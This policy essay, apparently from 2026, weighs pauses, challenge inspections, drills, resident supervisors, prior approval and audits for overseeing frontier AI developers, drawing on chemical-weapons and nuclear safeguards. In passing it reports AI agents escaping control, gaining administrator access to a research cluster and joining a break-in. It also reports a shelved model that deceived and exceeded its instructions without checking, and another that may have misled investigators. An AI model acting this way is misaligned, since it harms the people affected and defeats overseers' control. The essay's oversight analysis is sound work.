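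A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this reasoning with numbers. If a careful company has an 80% chance of a good outcome and its less careful rivals have 60%, stopping alone gives the rivals the lead and makes a good outcome less likely. The comparison leaves out the possibility that the rivals would stop too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project, his forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown.

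This disagreement is about pauses of months or years. Amodei says the leading American companies are in most cases no more than a few months apart, so a 72-hour stop would use up a small part of a typical lead. A six-month halt could erase the whole lead, perhaps irreversibly. The option value argument is therefore much stronger for short pauses than for long ones.

A government with the power to stop AI work can also use it for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and let the government approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The administration cited security, and the request may have been prudent, but officials who approve customers one at a time could also favour their friends.

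Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases and internal training, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is immature. He would still give governments this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

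In the joint laboratory, a member government with its own AI companies would gain from a long halt. The agreement can make an unjustified halt harder by requiring whoever orders one to name an event on the reporting list and point to the log entry that shows it. An independent reviewer can check afterwards whether the event happened.

### An inspection that any government can demand

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of a breach may demand an emergency inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any place on the other's territory. Member states have agreed that the suspected government has no right to refuse.

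The demand goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. Its 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. The North American environmental agreement instead required two of the three ministers to vote in favour before anything could proceed.

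| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW notifies the suspected government | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| That government starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of their arrival |
| Inspectors get access inside the boundary they asked for | Within 108 hours of their arrival |
| Inspectors finish | Within 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

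The host can keep inspectors out for up to five days after the shortest permitted notice. Once they are in, the host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, but must then try to show in some other way that it isn't hiding anything banned. Five days may be acceptable for a chemical plant, where traces can remain in walls and soil. In an AI laboratory, somebody could delete the logs in minutes, so an order to preserve evidence has to take effect before the inspectors set out.

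No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, and the OPCW has only rehearsed them. We can't tell from this disuse alone whether the power works. The threat of inspection may have deterred governments from cheating, or members may have been afraid to demand one.

Syria provides some evidence that governments are afraid, or at least reluctant, to demand inspections. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW then found repeated gaps in what Syria had declared about its weapons. Reports of new chemical attacks followed in 2014. Members had ample grounds for suspicion, but they relied on fact-finding missions and consultations instead of demanding an inspection. A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, they may seem to have cleared a guilty state.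 The threat of inspection may still have deterred governments elsewhere, but nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments decided not to start.

The joint laboratory can avoid part of the problem by tying stops to specified events, so that no government has to accuse another. It can also measure how often the power to order a stop goes unused when it should be used, which isn't possible under the chemical weapons treaty. If 20 logged events in a year met the threshold for a stop and staff ordered only two, people are afraid to use the power or have found ways around it. If no events met the threshold, the lack of stops is a good sign.

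### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, frontier developers slowed down several times, which gives some evidence of how they behave when stopping is expensive.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for concern, early evidence that its model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra did reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

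OpenAI planned to release Astra with restrictions, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

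Cancelling a launch weeks before its date is costly, so this is real evidence that a safety test can override a commercial plan. It is weaker evidence of a binding commitment, because outsiders don't know what score the model needed or how far it fell short. The public also learned of the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The delay was short, too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) covers the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. Withholding a model also protects only its would-be users. It does not by itself prevent theft or loss of control inside the company, where the July agents got loose.

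Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage of development and kept selling its existing models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

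The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Even if delaying training by six weeks hardly affects when dangerous capabilities arrive, it could greatly reduce the risk of theft, because it allows more security work before there are any weights to steal. The joint laboratory should therefore specify what a pause is meant to stop. If the danger comes from research that AI models help carry out, the laboratory has to pause that research as well as the next training run.

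Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout a period of rapid progress, and the longer wait to delay it by about two months. Using a model from Lifland's group, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay AI that far exceeds human abilities by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on the same uncertain model of how AI research speeds up.

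Outsiders can't easily check any of these pauses. Another reader of StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. A different reader replied that a whistleblower would expose Anthropic if it were only pretending to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

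Neither company in these cases stopped because of an unconfirmed alarm. OpenAI paused training after a break-in and cancelled a release after its own tests, while Anthropic acted when there had been no incident. The closest case was the alert of 27 June, when the run continued.

### Writing emergency plans into law

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such voluntary decisions into duties. China's emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply the same phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity. The paper recommends that regulators make each frontier developer write down which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result will trigger action and what the action will be.

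A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. A model that approaches a yellow line gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on release or further development. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it, so that authorities can plan before they need to act.

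The joint laboratory needs to plan both what a bad test result should lead to and who acts if an alarm in the middle of the night signals an intruder or an escaped agent. The proposal by Zhang and colleagues would help an overseer make the first decision early, but it gives less guidance on the second. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to settle who should act in an emergency.

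### Measuring response time with drills

A power that exists on paper may take longer to use than its deadline allows, and the overseer can find this out only by using it. American intelligence agencies have a system called CRITIC for sending urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified CIA history, according to which the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one in the system's first year. The State Department still runs regular exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. She suggests similar drills for dangerous AI capabilities.

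Delivering a message accounts for only part of the delay, so the laboratory's drills should test more than that. A tester could plant a harmless sign, such as an unexplained copy of a fake weights file, and record how long each of the six delays lasts. If the drill takes six hours and staff need four of them to reach a council member by phone, better monitoring won't help much. The drill should end with staff actually stopping a small run and restarting it, because a restart that takes two days makes every pause more disruptive than the rules assume.

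Passing a few drills is weak evidence that the system works. A system that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. Even 30 passes in a row leave some doubt, since a system that fails one time in ten would manage that about 4% of the time. At one drill a month, 30 drills would take two and a half years, so the laboratory should run short drills weekly and hold the full exercise with the council two or three times a year.

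Staff shouldn't know the date of a drill, because they will answer quickly if they expect a test. The council should schedule some drills for when it expects the worst results, such as the night before a long holiday.

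## Adding routine inspection and prior approval where alarms come too late

Drills can show the joint laboratory how fast it responds to an alarm, but they don't help when a danger gives no visible sign or moves faster than anyone can respond. For such dangers, the overseer has to inspect routinely, without waiting for a report, or require the laboratory to get approval before it takes a risk. Both cost money every year, even if nothing goes wrong, so the overseer has to decide where they are worth it.

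### Before the harm or after it

Economists have studied a similar choice between liability, which makes people careful because victims can sue them after the harm, and regulation, under which an authority enforces safety rules whether or not anyone has been hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each method costs to run.

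Liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it better than the authority does, because they can choose the cheapest precautions. Frontier developers know their own models and networks far better than any government does, but governments know more about biological weapons and about foreign spies who want model weights. Nobody understands loss of control well, though developers have their models' logs. If knowledge were the only consideration, an overseer should leave most technical choices about controlling models to developers and set detailed rules mainly for security and weapons.

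The worst cases of all three risks could cause more harm than a developer can pay for, which favours setting rules in advance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that people and firms in this position have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves the public $1 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer that could pay at most $100 billion in damages saves itself only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. The governments behind the joint laboratory could pay more, but they can often claim immunity from lawsuits in other countries' courts.

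The developer may also escape a lawsuit. People harmed with a stolen model may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone whose. If the attacker used several companies' models, victims will also find it hard to prove that any one of them contributed. Loss of control is easier to trace because the developer has records, but the victim has to know which developer to ask, and Hugging Face at first did not. If the developer in the example expects to pay in only one disaster out of four, the safeguard saves it $25 million, a fortieth of what the public gains.

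Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody suffered harm, while regulators have to check behaviour whether or not harm follows. The saving is large when a regulator would otherwise have to watch millions of drivers, but it matters much less for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. If, for illustration, each inspector cost a generous $500,000 a year, assigning twenty to each developer would cost $10 million per developer annually.

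Frontier AI therefore needs rules set in advance to prevent catastrophes, while liability can deal with most smaller harms. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulators know too little to get safety right alone, and that combining regulation with liability is generally best. A developer that passes an inspection should still be liable for the harm it causes.

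### How often to inspect

Suppose something goes wrong in secret and takes T days to reach the point of no return. If the overseer needs R days to respond, an inspection can prevent the harm only during the first T − R days. Inspections at most T − R days apart always come in time. At a longer interval of I days, if the trouble is equally likely to start at any moment between two inspections,

chance of being in time = (T − R)/I.

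With T = 30 and R = 10, an inspection has to fall within the first 20 days.

| Time between inspections | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|
| 20 days or less | 100% |
| 30 days | 67% |
| 90 days | 22% |
| 1 year | 5% |

Cutting the response time from ten days to two would raise the quarterly figure to only 31%, so this overseer gains more by inspecting every month.

The right inspection interval can change quickly. An inspector who read the agents' messages every 90 days, and could stop the runs within a day, would have had a 64% chance of acting in time during the 59 days between the first note and the Hugging Face break-in. After the rebuild, the agents needed only two and a half days, and the same inspector's chance would have been less than 2%. Inspections would have had to take place at least every 36 hours to be sure of stopping the agents in time.

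The formula assumes that every inspection finds whatever is wrong. If each inspection finds only 70% of problems, inspecting every 20 days catches 70% in time. Inspecting every 10 days catches 91%, if the two inspections miss problems independently.

It also assumes that nobody plans around the schedule. A thief who knows the dates can start the day after an inspection, and the next quarterly visit will come too late. The overseer can instead draw lots each morning, with a one in 90 chance of a visit that day. This catches 20% of 20-day problems, almost as many as a fixed schedule that nobody exploits, and leaves a thief no safe day to start. Catching 90% of them would take a surprise visit about every nine days on average.

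### Decisions that need permission

No inspection schedule works if responding takes longer than the harm takes to happen. Where an automatic cut-off isn't enough either, the overseer has to control the earlier decision that makes the danger possible.

Prior approval means that the laboratory may not go ahead until the overseer agrees. The council could require it for a few decisions:

- starting a training run much larger than the last one
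- giving agents internet access during tests of dangerous abilities
- copying the weights or moving them to another site
- releasing a model, or publishing its weights

Publishing the weights is the clearest case, because the decision itself is irreversible.

Requiring prior approval delays harmless plans as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a two-week review costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of catching a plan that would lead to a $100 billion loss. The review pays for itself if at least one plan in 2,500 is that dangerous. That may be true of the largest training runs but is unlikely to be true of routine experiments, so the list of activities that need approval should stay short.

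Reviewers also see only the plan, so they might have approved OpenAI's July tests without learning about the software service that the sandboxes shared. Inspectors therefore have to check afterwards that the laboratory is doing what the council approved. If the council misses its deadline, a smaller panel can decide instead. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let an overworked council approve a dangerous run by accident.

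### How nuclear inspectors set their clock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It bases its inspections on conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes the country has its factories ready and has already built and tested the bomb's other parts. The table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

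| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds or fresh mixed fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal still applies to highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency now also adapts its inspections to each country, so the goals are a guide rather than a fixed timetable.

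Cochran was puzzled that the goal for detecting a diversion of metal was a month, when converting the metal into weapon parts takes seven to ten days. He thought the conversion estimate was realistic, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. If conversion takes ten days, a monthly inspection has a 33% chance of finding a diversion in time for governments to respond before the parts are ready, even if they respond instantly. If they need more than ten days to agree on a response, the chance is zero. Cochran argued that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required.

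The goals are better than this suggests. Conversion time doesn't include the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb, and few countries have everything else they would need ready. The IAEA also aims to deter, and a government that expects to be discovered within a month may never start.

Stolen nuclear material takes time to convert into a weapon, so an overseer can detect the theft and still stop the thief from using the material. A thief who already has the chips can run stolen model weights almost immediately, so an AI overseer has to detect the theft before the copying finishes. Encrypting the weights adds a delay somewhat like the nuclear one, which lasts until the thief gets the key.

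Even a well-chosen inspection interval is useless if inspectors can't get in. The IAEA halted its checks in Iran when Israel attacked the country's nuclear sites in June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. By the end of July, the agency was telling Iran that the check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged sites but none of the attacked ones. Satellite pictures showed vehicles at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency couldn't visit to find out why. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspection impossible, and the IAEA replied that Iran had to cooperate even while the threats continued. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspectors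 still had no access to key sites in October, 16 months after the first attack.

The joint laboratory's founding agreement should specify what happens when inspectors can't get in, whatever the reason. For example, it could require any training run they can't see to stop until they can.

### Supervisors who stay

Inspectors in some industries are present almost all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Such supervisors read frequent reports, attend meetings and may ask for almost any document. Some can work remotely, since much of a bank's business, like an AI developer's, can be examined from a computer elsewhere.

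The legal scholar Peter Wills argues for this kind of supervision of AI developers in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision as giving officials both the power to gather information and wide discretion over what to do with it. He regards that discretion as a danger in itself, so he would allow supervision only where the goal is important enough to justify the risk, supervision could achieve it, and no other kind of regulation could. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

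Resident supervisors improve both parts of the inspection formula. They shorten the interval between inspections to a day or less, and they respond faster because they already know the systems and the staff. Suppose a problem becomes irreversible after 12 days. A quarterly inspector who needs ten days to respond has about a 2% chance of acting in time. A resident supervisor who checks every day and needs three days to respond will act in time whenever the problem is visible. A company also finds it harder to prepare for an inspector who can ask any question on any day.

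The most serious objection is capture, in which officials come to serve the company they oversee. A supervisor who works beside the same engineers for years may adopt their view of what is normal, or hope for a job with them. Financial and nuclear regulators have tried remedies such as moving supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before they can join a company they supervised, and examining one issue at several companies at once. These reduce the danger but don't remove it. On-site supervisors may also fail to act. In its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse, the Federal Reserve found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

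Cost is a weaker objection. On the earlier figures, even 20 supervisors for each of five developers would cost about $50 million a year, as much as one abandoned training run. Finding 100 qualified people may be harder than paying them. Few people understand frontier models well enough to question their developers, and developers can usually pay such experts more than a government can. One team could cover several developers, with specialists moving to wherever they are needed.

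Supervisors can also leak secrets or become targets for spies, so they should examine models on the laboratory's own computers and never take away a copy of the weights. Every member government may want its own supervisor at the joint laboratory, but a single team that answers to the whole council would be safer. Nine national supervisors would each give their own government a private view of the most valuable files.

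### What inspectors need to see

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended on access that OpenAI didn't have to give. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* calls giving that access an additional voluntary step. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research did the work at OpenAI's offices, without payment.

| | What OpenAI agreed to | What an overseer needs |
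|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days planned, six in the end | As long as the questions require |
| Period examined | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | Any period |
| Questions | Seven, agreed beforehand | Any question about safety |
| Excluded | Safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs | Nothing relevant to safety |
| Data | Supplied by OpenAI on request | Direct access to read the logs |
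| Main model | Not available for testing | A preserved copy to test on site |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The overseer gets everything, and only the public version leaves things out |

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They said the data was too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have had a much less reliable account.

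The investigation's dates also mattered. Platformer points out that they excluded 13 to 19 July, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An overseer would have wanted to know about that above all, because it concerned control of the developer's own computers.

OpenAI was more open than these terms required. It supplied raw reasoning, raised the limits on how fast the investigators could use its models, and let them speak in depth with nine researchers. The investigators reported that, except in the places they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Every inspection report should include such a statement. But a company with more to hide could have offered the same terms and disclosed less.

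The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. They relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI covered the cost of about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Inspectors should bring analysis tools that the developer doesn't supply, and check samples by hand.

### Yearly audits

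Illinois will be the first American state to require outside inspection of frontier developers. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may impose security and confidentiality rules.

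A yearly audit has only about a 5% chance of catching the 30-day problem in time, but it is much better at finding faults that last for months. For example, OpenAI's evaluation runs had no monitoring by default, and an auditor who asked which systems the monitors covered could have discovered this before any agent misbehaved. An audit is therefore best used to check that the alarms work.

The audit required by Illinois covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the safety plans that developers write for themselves (DLA Piper, 2026). A company with an undemanding plan can therefore pass by following it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired. Illinois requires checks for conflicts of interest, but it would be safer for the overseer to choose the auditor and bill the developer.

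Outside auditors may start work sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply. Because the commitments are voluntary, the accord gives an overseer much less power over the companies than a law would.

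### The case for repair instead of prevention

Some critics, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, think society should put less effort into preventing disasters and more into recovering from them. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that people predict badly, so a society that spends heavily on expected dangers has less left for unexpected ones. If it also forbids whatever nobody has proved safe, it loses the trial and error through which people learn to be safe. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict.

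Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They would rather adopt measures that help however AI develops, such as better defences against cyberattacks, than limit who may build powerful models. They argue that such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could affect everyone.

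Resilience has worked in cases like the PHP flaws, where owners could install a repair. But people learn from trial and error only if they survive the error and can correct it, which they can't do with a released pathogen or stolen weights. Events in 2026 also moved so fast that it is risky to count on decades of adjustment, although Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about how fast society adopts AI, and adoption can lag well behind what the models can do.

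Their argument is stronger against prior approval than against inspection. An inspector lets the experiment go ahead and learns from it, while a refusal ends it. Prior approval may also favor the largest companies, which can afford long reviews. This is another reason to keep the list of activities that need approval short.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build expertise, reporting rules and information-gathering powers now, and impose stricter limits only if they are clearly needed. They argue that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to build that capacity. This is a strong case for starting inspections early, since training inspectors takes years, but a weaker one for postponing every approval requirement. For some decisions, the first clear evidence of danger could be a disaster.

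### A mix for each risk

This table divides the work for the joint laboratory. The weekly check for weight theft assumes that a traffic limit makes copying the weights take 9.3 days and that responding takes two days, which leaves just over seven days to detect the theft.

| Risk | Alarm | Routine inspection | Prior approval | Reason for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Automatic cut-off for abnormal traffic, and reports of any unexplained copy | Weekly check of traffic, access lists and limits | Any new copy of the weights or new site for them | A complete copy is final, and a skilled thief may set off no alarm |
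| Loss of control | Tampering or unauthorised access stops the run | Supervisors review serious incidents daily | Much larger training runs, and dangerous tests with internet access | The warning may last only two or three days, and only the laboratory has the logs |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Suspicious accounts and refused DNA orders | Monthly tests of what models can do | Release of any model above the alert level, and any publication of weights | Police may stop an attacker who is still preparing, but nobody can recall a pathogen |
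| Misuse for cyberattacks | The main tool: account monitoring and reports from victims and security firms | Monthly tests of what models can do | Wide release, after trusted defenders have had early access | Attacks often leave traces, and defenders can repair much of the damage |
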